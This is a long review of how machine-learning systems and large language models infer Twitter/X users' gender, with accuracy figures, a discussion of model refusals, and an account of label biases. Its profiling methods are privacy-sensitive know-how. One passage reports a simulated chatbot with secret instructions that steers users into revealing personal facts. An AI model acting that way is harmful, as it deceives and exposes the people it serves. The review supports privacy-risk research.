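Takahashi and colleagues started from an image network that was about as accurate as their text network. Their winning system has three parts.

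The text part represents each word as a FastText vector of 100 numbers, which the team pre-trained on millions of tweets (10.72 million for English). A bidirectional GRU then processes the words of each tweet in order. Pooling reduces its output to one vector per tweet and then one per user, and a further layer converts the user's vector to 100 numbers.

For the images, the team fine-tuned VGG-16 on PAN's users. The network turns each of a user's ten pictures into a list of 4,096 numbers. The system then averages the ten lists and reduces the average to 100 numbers.

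The fusion part multiplies every text number by every image number, which gives a grid of 10,000 products, and keeps the largest value in each row and each column:

$$G_{m,l} = r^{\text{txt}}_m\, r^{\text{img}}_l, \qquad g^{\text{txt}}_m = \max_l G_{m,l}, \qquad g^{\text{img}}_l = \max_m G_{m,l}.$$

The 200 maxima go into a small neural network that predicts the user's gender. The team trained the text and image parts separately, then connected them and trained the whole system.

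For example, if the text numbers are 2 and −1 and the image numbers are 3 and 0.5, the rows of the grid are (6, 1) and (−3, −0.5). The row maxima are 6 and −0.5, and the column maxima are 6 and 1.

Each row maximum is a text value multiplied by the largest image value if the text value is positive, or by the smallest if it is negative. The image features therefore only rescale the text features, using the same two factors throughout, and the calculation can't identify which text feature an image is relevant to. Takahashi and colleagues overstate what it does when they interpret a row maximum as the importance of one text feature in light of the image features. Any finer interaction has to come from the later layers, which could also take simply concatenated text and image features as input.

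The team compared its grid with plain joining on a tenth of the training users, which it had held back. In English, the grid classified 90.3% of users correctly and plain joining 86.3%, a difference of twelve users out of 300. The grid was 1.3 points ahead in Spanish and tied in Arabic. The team did not submit the plain version to the official test, so the evidence for the grid over plain joining comes from these small samples.

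| System, official PAN 2018 test | Arabic | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takahashi's text network | 77.1% | 79.7% | 78.6% |
| Takahashi's image network | 77.2% | 81.6% | 77.3% |
| Takahashi's combined system | 78.5% | 85.8% | 81.6% |
| Best text-only system (Ottawa) | 80.9% | 82.2% | 82.0% |

In English, accuracy was 79.68% with text, 81.63% with images and 85.84% with both. Using both added about 6 percentage points over text alone, or 117 more users classified correctly out of 1,900, and 4.2 points over images alone. Rangel and colleagues, who organised the task, give the gain over text as 7.73%, which is the relative increase (85.84/79.68 = 1.0773).

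Most of a gain like this has to come from users for whom the text and image networks predict different genders. If the two networks' errors had been independent, both would have been right for about 65% of users and both wrong for about 4%, and their predictions would have differed for the remaining 31%. To reach 85.84% accuracy, the combined system would have had to classify about two thirds of that last group correctly.

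The result did not hold in Arabic or Spanish. Fusion added 1.4 points to the text score in Arabic and about 3 in Spanish, and the Ottawa team's n-gram system was still more accurate in both. Takahashi's team came first in English, second in Spanish and seventh in Arabic, so its overall win depended on its English result. Arabic had half as many training users as English or Spanish, which may explain part of the difference.

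Newer networks have not improved on the 2018 English result. Movahedi Nia and colleagues paired their fine-tuned BERT with a Vision Transformer, which splits a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and applies self-attention to them as BERT does to words. They fine-tuned the Vision Transformer on about 1,400 profile pictures that they had sorted by hand into female, male and unknown. For each user, a small neural network combined 50 scores, three for each of ten pictures and two for each of ten blocks of tweets. Accuracy on the English test users was 79.94% with pictures alone, 81.89% with text alone and 85.52% with both. The combined system classified six fewer users correctly than Takahashi's system.

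Movahedi Nia and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the 50 numbers. An SVM and boosted decision trees came within 0.05 points of the neural network, but naive Bayes got only 82%, which is 3.5 points below the network and barely more than the text alone. Overlap among the numbers probably explains much of that gap, since naive Bayes treats its inputs as independent and 20 of the 50 come from one network processing one person's tweets.

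Late fusion also works with more than two sources. *Gender detection of Twitter users based on multiple information sources* (2018) describes a final classifier that combines the predictions of four others and reaches 93.2% accuracy in English and 96.9% in Portuguese.

### How M3 works

M3, the system by Wang and colleagues that appeared above as an image classifier, combines the display name, the screen name (the handle after the @ sign), the biography and the profile picture. These come with every account, and M3 uses no tweets because it is meant for researchers who take a random sample of tweets and may see each account only once. Leaving out tweets also avoids circular results in studies of how men and women write, since sorting users by their writing would partly determine the findings. M3 also predicts age and whether an account belongs to an organisation.

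A separate bidirectional LSTM processes each of the three text fields character by character. Characters suit a system for 32 languages because a few thousand cover them all, whereas a list of words would run to millions. M3 also gives each character a second list of numbers that represents the language, so the same ending can count differently in different languages. This helps with names like Andrea, whose usual gender varies by language.

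M3 processes the profile image with DenseNet, a CNN in which each layer receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in its block. After training the text and image networks separately, Wang and colleagues removed the networks' output layers and connected the remaining parts to two shared layers of 2,048 units each. This is feature fusion, applied to features that the networks had already learned to extract.

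The first labels came from Twitter biographies, written in five languages, that mentioned the user's gender. The team replaced the word that revealed gender with a blank marker so that the network had to find other clues. The biographies provided labels for 3.98 million users, but most of them wrote in English, and M3 had almost no examples in many of its 32 languages.

Co-training uses predictions from one source, text or images, to label training data for the other. The team trained the image network first, reasoning that faces vary less between countries than words do, and used it to classify about 37 million unlabelled profiles. It accepted a classification as a label if the network gave it a probability of at least 0.9. For example, if the image network classifies a clear portrait on a Slovenian profile as female with a probability of 0.96, the text network can train on the name and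 biography as an example of a woman's profile in Slovenian.

The text network also trained on word-by-word translations of the biographies. These translations read badly, but biographies are often just lists of nouns, and the team kept a translation only if the dictionary covered at least 80% of the biography's words. The text network then labelled more profiles in turn.

Image co-training added 2.26 million gender labels and text co-training 8.28 million, for a final set of 14.53 million. Nearly three quarters of the labels used to train the full model were predictions by its own components. The 0.9 threshold excludes uncertain predictions but not confident mistakes, which the full model will tend to learn.

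Wang and colleagues also hid inputs at random while training the full model. In each example, each of the four sources had a one-in-four chance of being replaced, pictures with random noise and text with an empty marker, so all four were visible only about a third of the time. Without this step, a network tends to rely on whichever source is easiest to learn from and fails when that source is missing, such as when a user has no biography or photograph.

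### What each source adds to M3

Wang and colleagues restricted M3 to text or to pictures and tested it on two sets of users to measure how much each source contributed. The scores are macro-F1 for gender.

| Version of M3 | Users with gender in their biography, mostly English | Users labelled by annotators, 32 languages |
|---|---|---|
| All four inputs | 0.918 | 0.915 |
| Without the picture | 0.905 | 0.862 |
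| Without the text | 0.743 | 0.837 |
| All inputs, no co-training or translation | 0.918 | 0.875 |
| Always the more common gender | 0.377 | 0.334 |

Text contributes more than the picture on both sets, and much of that comes from names. In a separate comparison, M3 reached 0.828 from the display name alone and 0.907 from all three text fields. Once a name is available, a picture has little to add, which is why removing it costs only 0.013 on the mostly English set. PAN's users came without names, so pictures had more room to help there. (General models now do better than M3 without any special training, by 98% to 94% on the 263 X users tested by Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*.)

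On the multilingual set, removing the picture lowers the score by 0.053, four times as much. One likely reason is that names and biographies are harder to classify in languages with few training examples. Another is that the annotators had seen the profile pictures, and there is evidence that people judge gender mainly from pictures. In *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), online workers labelled the gender of social media users from text, an image or both. Workers who saw both gave nearly the same answers as those who saw only the image, and significantly different answers from those who saw only the text. The multilingual labels are therefore biased towards what the pictures suggest, and 0.053 probably overestimates how much pictures reveal about self-declared gender.

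The mostly English set has the opposite weakness. People whose biographies mention their gender probably leave more clues elsewhere in the text than people whose biographies don't. The 0.905 for text alone may therefore be too high for ordinary accounts.

Co-training and translation made no difference on the mostly English set, but they raised the multilingual score from 0.875 to 0.915. This would be expected if they help mainly by supplying examples in languages that had none. Part of the improvement may again reflect the labels, since co-training begins with the image network and so trains the text networks to match its predictions from pictures.

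Pictures can contribute more than text. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six vision-language models on more than 500 artificial profiles with AI-written posts and AI-generated pictures. The models had to infer each invented user's sex, and two other models graded the answers from 0 to 100. The average score was 18.53 from text alone and 92.92 from text and pictures together. Random guessing would have scored about 50, so the models must often have given no usable answer from the text. The posts contained none of the real names or self-descriptions that M3 relies on, and the generated pictures apparently showed the user far more often than pictures in real timelines do.

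A picture can also make a system more confident without making it more accurate. *GPT-4V(ision) as A Social Media Analysis Engine* (2023) tested an early OpenAI vision-language model on a post celebrating victory in a video game tournament. GPT-4V gave no firm answer from the text alone, but when the researchers added a photograph of three women holding a trophy, it classified the user as likely to be female. The researchers point out that the user could still be a man, in which case the picture would have strengthened the model's bias.

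## Large language models that guess gender without task training

Almost every accurate system described so far learned from labelled users. M3 trained on 14.5 million gender labels, and even a classifier built on a frozen image network needs a few thousand. A large language model (LLM), a general text model such as GPT-5, can guess gender without being trained on such labels. Someone pastes in a profile or some posts, asks whether the writer is a man or a woman, and gets an answer, usually with reasons.

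### Why a general model can answer

An LLM learns by predicting the next word (strictly, the next token) in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. To do this well, it must learn a lot about people. After "Robert forgot", "his" is far more likely than "her", so the model learns the usual gender of Robert and thousands of other names without being given a list. It also learns that people who write "my husband" mostly describe themselves as women. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and answer questions.

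The answer to a question about gender is then one more predicted word. The model computes a score $z_w$ for every possible next word *w*. If it may answer only "female" or "male", the probability of the first is

$$P(\text{female}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{female}}}}{e^{z_{\text{female}}} + e^{z_{\text{male}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{female}} - z_{\text{male}})}}.$$

Logistic regression uses the same formula, with a weighted sum of n-grams in place of the difference between the two scores. It learns its weights from labelled users, whereas an LLM's scores come from general training and nobody has adjusted them to the group of people in question. When the text contains few clues, the LLM gives whatever default answer it has learned, much as the vision-language models in Marin-Llobet and colleagues' test answered "male" for most workers without a visible face.

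Chatbot users see only the chosen word. They can ask for a confidence figure, but the model also produces that figure by predicting text, and it may not match how often the model is right.

A language model can profile someone who does not appear in its training data. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish two privacy problems that people often confuse. A model can repeat personal data it memorised in training, or it can infer new information from text a user gives it. Deleting someone's posts from the training data helps with the first problem but not the second. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting users' chats from direct exposure. The remaining 8% covered inference and two other problems.

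### The first large test, on Reddit comments

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the second problem with a test in *Beyond Memorization*. They read 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and looked for eight attributes: sex, age, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. For each attribute they could identify, they recorded its value, how certain they were and how hard it was to find. The work took about 112 hours.

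The annotators could label sex for 311 of the 520 people, more than for any other attribute. On a five-point difficulty scale, 233 of those labels were in the two easiest grades and none was in the hardest.

Nine LLMs were then given the comments and prompted to infer the same attributes. The best got about 85% of the labels right on the first try, averaged over all eight attributes. The paper also reports 95% within three tries, but that figure isn't informative for sex, since two tries cover both answers. The human readers had an advantage because they could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models had only the comments. The paper puts the models' cost at 1/100 of the human readers' and their time at 1/240, which would reduce 112 hours of reading to about 28 minutes.

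The 85% figure measures how often guesses matched Staab and colleagues' own judgments, for people whose attributes they could infer. About 40% of the profiles had no label for sex, and a model would presumably have the most trouble with those people.

The same paper also tested GPT-4 on the PAN 2018 data, where it beat every earlier system by a wide margin. Trained text classifiers had reached about 82% on the English part of that dataset, and fine-tuned BERT had not improved on that. Because GPT-4 was trained on much of the web, it could have seen some of those tweets in training. Staab and colleagues checked their Reddit data for memorisation and found that the models had memorised only a few common quotations and web addresses.

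Large language models change gender inference in three ways. First, it no longer requires labelled data. Burger and colleagues had to follow links from Twitter to blogs to collect their labels, and PAN's organisers spent years on their datasets. Second, it takes no special skill and little money. Pipal and colleagues paid about $28 in fees for two commercial models to label roughly 40,000 names each. Third, it is easy to infer other attributes at the same time, because asking a model for eight takes hardly more effort than asking for one. A user who would not mind a stranger guessing her gender may mind if the stranger also guesses her age, income and town.

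Staab and colleagues also describe how a model could collect personal facts without waiting for people to post them. A company or criminal could run a chatbot that appears to serve a harmless purpose, such as giving travel advice, but has secret instructions to steer the conversation towards questions whose answers reveal personal facts. When they simulated such a chatbot with existing models, it succeeded in drawing out those facts.

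In 2024 Tömekçe and three of the four authors extended the idea from comments to photographs in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*. As with text, this requires no labelled examples or fine-tuning.

### Names, posts and pictures on X

In the most detailed test on social media profiles, Yang and colleagues found that general models did better than M3. They gave the models progressively more information about the same 263 X users, 146 men and 117 women, all apparently living in the United States. They told the models to reason through the clues step by step, choose a gender, an age band and a race or ethnicity, and answer "unknown" if there was too little evidence.

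| Information given | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Age band | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle and display name | 94% | 69% | 35% | 23% |
| Plus biography | 94% | 72% | 44% | 30% |
| Plus one tweet | 95% | 77% | 51% | 40% |
| Plus two more tweets | 97% | 80% | 52% | 41% |
| Plus profile picture | 98% | 85% | 58% | 49% |

Names accounted for nearly all of the performance on gender. Adding the biography did not improve it, three tweets raised it by three points, and the picture raised it by one. The extra information improved predictions of age and race much more.

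The last column is the share of users for whom all three attributes are right. If errors on the three were independent, this share would be the product of the separate accuracies. With the picture, that product is 0.98 × 0.58 × 0.85 = 0.48, close to the observed 49%. So although gender is nearly always right, about half of the profiles contain at least one error.

GPT-5 made the guesses in the first four rows. For the fifth, the researchers switched to GPT-4o, an older model, because they could not send pictures to GPT-5 through the interface they were using. The last one-point gain in accuracy, about three users, therefore reflects a change of model as well as the addition of pictures, and the effect of pictures alone could be somewhat larger or smaller.

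Yang and colleagues also compared the general models with three trained systems, using the same inputs for each comparison. With names, biography and picture, the general model scored 98% and M3 scored 94%, a difference of about ten users. The paper credits GPT-5 with this result too, but the model was presumably GPT-4o because the test involved pictures. From the handle alone, GPT-5 scored 91%, and two older name classifiers scored 84% and 78%.

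These figures are very high, partly because of how the researchers built the sample. They searched for people who had posted about their own birthdays and kept only those whose gender was evident from pronouns or a selfie. Annotators then labeled each person using the pronouns in the biography, the first name and the selfies, and dropped anyone who was ambiguous. If an account is named "Emily", the annotator and the model may both infer "female" from the name, and the model's answer counts as correct even though nobody asked the account's owner. The test therefore partly measures whether the model follows the same cues as the annotators, and it leaves out accounts where those cues are missing or conflict, such as one with a cartoon avatar and a nickname.

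The paper is also unclear about how many profiles were labelled. According to one passage, annotators labelled a subset of 120, but another describes all 263 as labelled, and the results refer to all 263. If only 120 were labelled, each percentage point of accuracy represents about one user.

### Models that look up the account themselves

Yang and colleagues collected the profile data and gave it to the model. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave models with web access only a user's handle. X and other platforms have restricted the bulk data feeds that earlier studies relied on, and a model that can browse may get around the restriction.

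The researchers first tested the models on invented people. They created 48 X accounts, one for each combination of two genders, four age groups, two political leanings and three social classes. GPT-4o wrote the tweets and biographies and made the profile pictures, and research assistants posted 30 tweets per account over 15 days. The researchers kept the accounts private until the end, then opened them to the public for 24 hours and queried the models. X suspended 21 accounts, mostly after they went public, which left 27.

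GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model also from OpenAI, both got the gender right for 93% of the accounts. Llama-3-8B-Web, a small open model, got 41% right and labelled no account female. GPT-4o's accuracy is not very impressive, because it had written the tweets itself, with instructions to reflect each person's gender. It may only have recognised the patterns it uses when writing as a woman or a man.

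The second, much more informative test used 1,384 people from a 2018 survey who had given researchers their Twitter handles and stated their own gender. o3 scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 78%. About 55% of the original survey participants were women, so always answering "female" would have scored about 55%.

The survey result also depended a great deal on how the researchers asked.

| Form of the request | o3, handle | o3, link | GPT-4o, handle | GPT-4o, link |
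|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished sentence for the model to complete | 79% | 72% | 78% | 65% |
| Question with a chatbot role described | 74% | 68% | 77% | 60% |
| Plain question | 59% | 60% | 76% | 73% |

When asked a plain question, o3 did little better than always answering "female", but it scored 20 points higher when given an unfinished sentence about the same people and handles. Giving a link instead of a handle usually lowered the score, although both lead to the same page. Trained classifiers have no comparable sensitivity to how the question is posed. The 79% and 78% are the best of six attempts per model on the same people, so a new group would probably give slightly lower figures.

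Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on users' names. The models guessed gender about as accurately on suspended accounts, where visitors can see only the name and picture, as on live accounts, which had 30 tweets each. All three models also did better on accounts with a profile picture than on those without. The samples are too small for any of these differences to be statistically significant, but the survey result is also consistent with reliance on names, because a browsing model with access to the whole account did only about as well as Burger and colleagues' classifier did from the screen name alone.

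A model may guess a user's gender without opening the account. Mistral, another model in the study, mostly guessed wrong, and when the researchers asked it to explain a guess, it responded that it could not access Twitter accounts. GPT-4o did retrieve posts, replies and biographies in the researchers' checks, but it is unclear from the paper how often it did so for the 1,384 survey participants.

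A model that browses the web can also find a gender that the user has stated elsewhere, without inferring it. Mireshghallah and Li treat this as a separate danger, which they call attribute aggregation. In their example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. A staff page that refers to the user as "she" would reveal gender in the same way.

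### Text without a name

Names account for much of LLMs' accuracy in guessing gender. Without names, accuracy depends on how much text is available. With about a hundred tweets per user, GPT-4o-mini roughly matched the best trained classifiers on PAN 2017's English data.

From a single post, LLMs guess gender little better than the classifiers of 2011. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had stated their gender in a YouGov survey. In a side experiment, they asked models to guess the author's characteristics from one post at a time. Anthropic's model, apparently Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right about gender 69% of the time, while always answering "female" would have been right 54% of the time. Burger and colleagues' classifier did almost as well from one random tweet, with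 a similar baseline. The posts in the newer study averaged 92 characters, and most contained a link or a mention, so many of them gave any system almost no evidence to use.

Claude still did better on gender than on the other attributes in that experiment. Its guesses about race were right 79% of the time, but 79% of the authors were white, so guessing "white" every time would have been just as accurate. It correctly identified 96% of the white authors and 17% of the Black authors. Of the nine attributes, Claude beat the simple baseline only on gender and political ideology.

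Longer text does not help much if it is formal. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models to guess the gender of members of the European Parliament from their debate speeches. Accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 65.2% on a test set in which 59% of the speakers were men. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, labelled 71% of the women as men but only 18% of the men as women. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate overall, at 61.0%, but its mistakes were spread evenly between the two groups. Policy speeches contain few personal clues, such as mentions of a husband, and staff may well have written them.

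The models in that test also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The paper evaluates these ratings with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher "female" rating than a randomly chosen man, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o had the highest AUC, at 0.66. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy of the five models but an AUC of only 0.56. Keeping only the confident guesses would not have improved accuracy much.

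### Agents that work through a whole account

The models in these tests date from 2023 to 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and let them work on an account for several minutes instead of answering once.

The benchmark has 50 invented users, with ten posts each and 1,569 images in total. Each user has 28 personal attributes, including gender, and the designers planted clues to about 16 of them in the user's posts. Inferring 63% of the planted attributes requires combining clues from at least two posts. The designers based the kinds of information users reveal on real accounts from Instagram and the Chinese platform Rednote, but did not copy any content from them.

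The best system, Argus, first skims all the posts and records what they show. It then proposes guesses, picks one, and chooses a tool to check it, such as text recognition, web search or a map. A second model assesses whether the new evidence supports the guess. If it does, the guess becomes evidence for later ones. If the evidence is too weak, the guess stays open until another post provides relevant evidence. In one case, a sign in a photograph showed a housing estate name used in several cities, and a district name in a picture from a later post identified the city.

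| System | Planted attributes found |
|---|---|
| One pass over the text only | 34% |
| Each post's text and pictures in turn | 49% |
| One agent with search and map tools | 63% |
| Argus | 71% |

The paper doesn't give a separate score for gender. The closest it comes is a group of six identity attributes, in which gender sits with name, birthday, birthplace, appearance and family members. The score there is a weighted one,

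$$\text{exposure} = \frac{\sum_j g_j\, s_j}{\sum_j s_j},$$

where $g_j$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how precisely the system got attribute *j*, and $s_j$ is how sensitive that attribute is for that user, from 1 to 5. Argus scored 0.61 on the identity group and the text-only system 0.26. Because gender usually has a low sensitivity and an address a high one, a system could get every user's gender right and barely move its total.

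Argus is a poor choice for inferring gender alone. It made 46 model calls per user and took about nine minutes, while the text-only pass made one call and took half a minute, and a name or selfie would usually reveal gender either way. Argus is useful for inferring the rest of the profile. The 71% is hard to apply to real users because the test users were invented and the designers made sure there were clues to find. GPT-5.5 was both the main investigator and the judge of the answers, though human checkers agreed with more than 90% of its verdicts.

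### When models decline to guess

A trained classifier always returns a label, but an LLM may refuse to guess a user's gender. Staab and colleagues reported in 2023 that most models answered such requests without objection. Later tests disagree widely on how often models refuse.

| Test | Input | Model | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | X handle | GPT-4o, o3, Llama-3-8B-Web | 0% |
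| Pagan and colleagues | One post | Claude | 1–25%, depending on the attribute |
| Pagan and colleagues | One post | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76–99%, depending on the attribute |
| Pipal and colleagues | Chinese given name | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% |
| Pipal and colleagues | Chinese given name | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% |
| Pipal and colleagues | Chinese given name | Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% |

Some of these blanks are refusals to guess gender at all and others reflect uncertainty about the name, and the totals count both together. For the Chinese names, uncertainty is the better explanation. Pipal and colleagues also gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the names of 300 political scientists, most of them Western names, and it labelled about nine in ten, with 97% of the labels right. If the model refused to guess gender as a rule, it would have left those names blank too.

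Models seem more likely to refuse on principle when the request looks like a question about a particular person. When Pipal and colleagues asked for the race of a sample of North Carolina voters, Haiku labelled about half from their full names, but only 31% once the request included the voter's county, which should have made the guess easier. One wording drew refusals for 99% of the names. The results on posts and handles don't fit this explanation. A handle identifies a person more directly than a post does, yet GPT-4o never refused a handle and GPT-4o mini refused most posts. Differences in wording and between models probably explain this, but nobody has run the same request across all these settings.

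Refusals can make LLMs look more accurate than they are. Haiku matched the more common gender for 85.1% of the Chinese names it labelled, against 70.4% for Genderize.io, which labelled far more names. Haiku's lead came from leaving harder names unlabelled, since the two tied at 85.4% on the 735 names that both labelled. Gemini was more accurate than Genderize.io on the 2,308 names that both labelled, at 87.7% to 80.9%.

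Missing labels can distort a count of women more than wrong labels do. Haiku labelled 10.4% of the mostly female Chinese names as female, Gemini 40.8% and Genderize.io 61.6%. If the people without labels also differ in what the study measures, the results will be biased even when every label is correct. This happened with the North Carolina voters, where Haiku tended to answer "unknown" for older Black voters. Based on its labels, the average age gap between white and Black voters was about ten years, but the true gap was 4.3 years.

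Refusals don't protect users much, because small open models run on an ordinary computer, where no provider can watch or block the requests. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* tested two of them on programmers' usernames. Llama-3-8B matched human readers' judgments on 88% and Mistral-7B on 80%, compared with 84% for the purpose-built tool that the study relied on (86% after the researchers corrected some of the human judgments). Alizadeh and colleagues want providers to block the profiling of accounts in their public products and keep it available to verified researchers. That would stop a casual user of a hosted chatbot, but anyone who has already copied the names and posts could still run a small model at home.

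## What the accuracy figures mean for real users

General models guessed the gender of one set of X users with up to 98% accuracy, and of another set with 79%. The two tests used different models and inputs, but they also selected users differently. Yang and colleagues replaced every user whose gender looked ambiguous, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues included survey participants regardless of how their profiles looked. How well a test predicts a classifier's performance on ordinary accounts depends heavily on how the researchers chose the users. Performance also depends on the share of women in the group where someone wants to use the classifier, which no benchmark can supply.

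### How users get their labels

Most test sets contain only users whose gender was easy to establish. Burger and colleagues took gender labels from menus on the blogs that Twitter users linked to, which let them label about 184,000 of the 18.5 million users in their collection, or 1%. Even among users with a suitable blog, 22.7% had not stated a gender there. Those users averaged 18.5 tweets in the sample, against 24.1 for women and 20.1 for men, so a classifier would have had less text to work with. The researchers warn that people with blogs may differ from Twitter users in general, but add that the method excluded nearly all spammers.

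M3 started from phrases in biographies such as "26 y/o dude". Such phrases are rare, and women seem to write more of them. In the 1,000 descriptions that Burger's team checked, 105 of the 150 users with an obvious clue to gender (70%) were women, while the dataset was 55% female. A training set built from biographies will therefore tend to have too many women and too many people who mention their gender.

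For M3's multilingual test, Wang and colleagues picked up to 200 random users in each of 32 languages and showed each profile to three annotators, who could also answer "don't know" or say that the account belonged to several people or to an organisation. Agreement on gender was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), against 0.57 for age. The researchers kept the 4,732 profiles, out of a possible 6,400, on which at least two annotators agreed. They may therefore have dropped up to about a quarter of the profiles, presumably the ones that a classifier would also find hardest.

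A fourth method uses first names. In *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen kept only users whose first name occurs more than 1,000 times in US Social Security records, about 9,000 names, and gave each user the more common gender for that name. Few of these names were ambiguous. For the median user, 99.6% of people with the same name had the same gender.

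The methods differ in whom they lose.

| Source of the label | User with a pseudonym | User who gives few clues | Non-binary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu on a linked blog | Stays in if the blog states a gender | Stays in if the blog states a gender | Drops out, or gets the menu option they picked |
| Phrase in the biography | Stays in if the biography has such a phrase | Drops out | Mostly drops out |
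| Common first name | Drops out, or gets the gender of the invented name | Stays in | Gets the usual gender of the name |
| Annotators' reading of the profile | Drops out unless the picture or biography settles it | Drops out | Drops out, or gets the gender they appear to have |

These datasets either leave out non-binary users or label them wrongly, so none of the accuracy figures counts errors on such users. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that M3 does not support non-binary identities, and suggest reading its probability as a position on a graded scale of gender instead of a yes-or-no answer. That reading is doubtful, because a probability near 0.5 can result from a mixed gender presentation or equally from a lack of evidence, as when the profile picture shows a dog and the biography is blank.

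Dropping unclear users can make a classifier look much more accurate than it is on all users. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of the clear profiles, which make up three quarters of all accounts, and for 65% of the rest. Its accuracy would be 95% in a test on the clear profiles, but 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 65 = 87.5% on everyone. The 65% is invented because researchers who discard unclear users never measure it.

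### People who don't write like their label

Better labels would not solve the whole problem, because some people's posts suggest the wrong gender. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) demonstrates this with a Dutch online game in which players read 20 to 40 tweets by one person and guessed the person's sex and age. Annotators had already determined both from everything they could find, including Facebook and LinkedIn profiles. The researchers replaced names in the tweets with similar ones so that players could not look anyone up. After cleaning, they had 41,989 guesses about 200 Twitter users, or about 210 per user.

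Players who made at least seven guesses were right about a user's sex 71% of the time on average. A logistic regression on single words was right 69% of the time. The majority vote of all the players was right for 84% of the users and wrong for 16 men and 16 women.

One of those men was a 16-year-old boy who wrote things like "lalaloveya" followed by a heart. Of the 181 players who saw his tweets, 77% took him for a girl. On his account he talked mostly with female friends, and the researchers suggest that he had adapted his style to theirs. By contrast, 96% of players correctly guessed that a 15-year-old who greeted her "cutiesss" was a girl. Only 46% correctly guessed the gender of a 40-year-old woman who joked about the fall of the Dutch government.

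The players and the classifier tended to fail on the same people. The classifier misclassified 31% of all users, but 66% (21 of 32) of those whom most players got wrong. If the errors had been independent, the two would have shared about ten. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that between 10.5% and 16% of Dutch Twitter users don't write the way people associate with their sex, and they ask whether systems that use only text can be expected to do much better than the crowd.

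The accuracy ceiling is higher than 84%. Classifiers with hundreds of posts per user have reached 88% to 90%, and Burger's classifier easily beat human readers who had the same tweets. The players also saw very little text, and 121 of the 200 users were under 20. But the shared errors are good evidence that part of the difficulty comes from the users themselves. Better software would help less with the 16-year-old than with someone who has simply posted few tweets.

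Bamman and colleagues approached the same question by having a program sort their Twitter users into 20 clusters by the words they used, with no information about gender. They had first discarded some men at random to get equal numbers of men and women. Of the 17 clusters with more than 100 users, 14 were at least 60% male or 60% female.

Several clusters reversed the overall pattern for their majority gender. Across all users, women used fewer words found in a standard dictionary than men did, and more emoticons, abbreviations and spellings like "luv". The cluster with the largest share of women, at 90%, did the opposite. Its typical words were "hubs" (for husband), "recipe", "fabric" and "blogging", and it used spellings like "luv" 1.93 times per hundred words, compared with 3.35 for all men and 3.55 for all women. Men swore more than women overall, at 0.69 taboo words per hundred compared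 with 0.47, but four mostly male clusters, focused on software, technology marketing, sport and politics, swore less than the average woman. A cluster with features of African-American English was 74% male and had by far the highest rate of non-standard spellings, although women used more of these overall.

The mostly female clusters included 1,242 men, and the mostly male ones included 1,052 women. These 2,294 people make up about 18% of the users in the 17 clusters. Some may be mislabelled, since the researchers assumed that people use their real first names. But the names were so clearly gendered that such errors can hardly account for so many people.

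### Topic and type of writing

Much of what a text classifier treats as gender is topic. Bamman's team found that men mentioned named people, teams, companies and products about 30% more often than women. This seems to be because men were more likely to be in the sport, politics and technology clusters. Women in those clusters used such names about as often as the men there, and well above the rate of the average man. Topic is therefore a simpler explanation for the gap than a more informative male writing style, which some linguists had proposed.

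The paper cites an earlier study of blogs, by Susan Herring and John Paolillo, that found a similar result. Women more often kept diary blogs, and men more often kept blogs that linked to outside material. Within each kind of blog, the apparent differences between men and women in their use of pronouns, prepositions and other word classes disappeared.

Relying on topic hardly matters in a benchmark that draws users from all of Twitter, where topic is a legitimate clue to gender, but it causes problems when the classifier is applied to a community with one topic. In the cluster whose typical words included "api", "ios" and "developers", 14.6% of the users were women. A classifier trained on the general population would probably label most of these women as men because they write about software. Its accuracy in the cluster might still look excellent, because labelling every user male would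 be correct for 85% of them.

The type of text also affects accuracy, though less predictably than one might think. In PAN's 2016 competition, the teams trained their systems on tweets, and Rangel and colleagues tested them on other kinds of text.

| Test material | Test users | Best gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English social media posts (preliminary round) | 348 | 55.75% |
| Spanish social media posts (preliminary round) | 64 | 70.31% |
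| English blogs | 78 | 75.64% |
| Spanish blogs | 56 | 73.21% |
| Dutch student reviews | 500 | 61.80% |

The accuracy in the first row is probably low because the social media posts, or their labels, were hard to learn from, not because the genre changed. Two years earlier, teams that could train on posts of the same kind had reached only 54.21% on the same test users.

Systems trained on tweets lost no accuracy on blogs. The best one scored 75.64% on English blogs, while the best score in 2014 for training and testing on English tweets was 73.38%. With 78 test users, the margin of error is nearly ten points, so this does not prove that blogs are easier. A likely reason accuracy did not fall is that the organisers had found both the bloggers and the tweeters through LinkedIn profiles, so the systems were tested on the same kind of people they were trained on.

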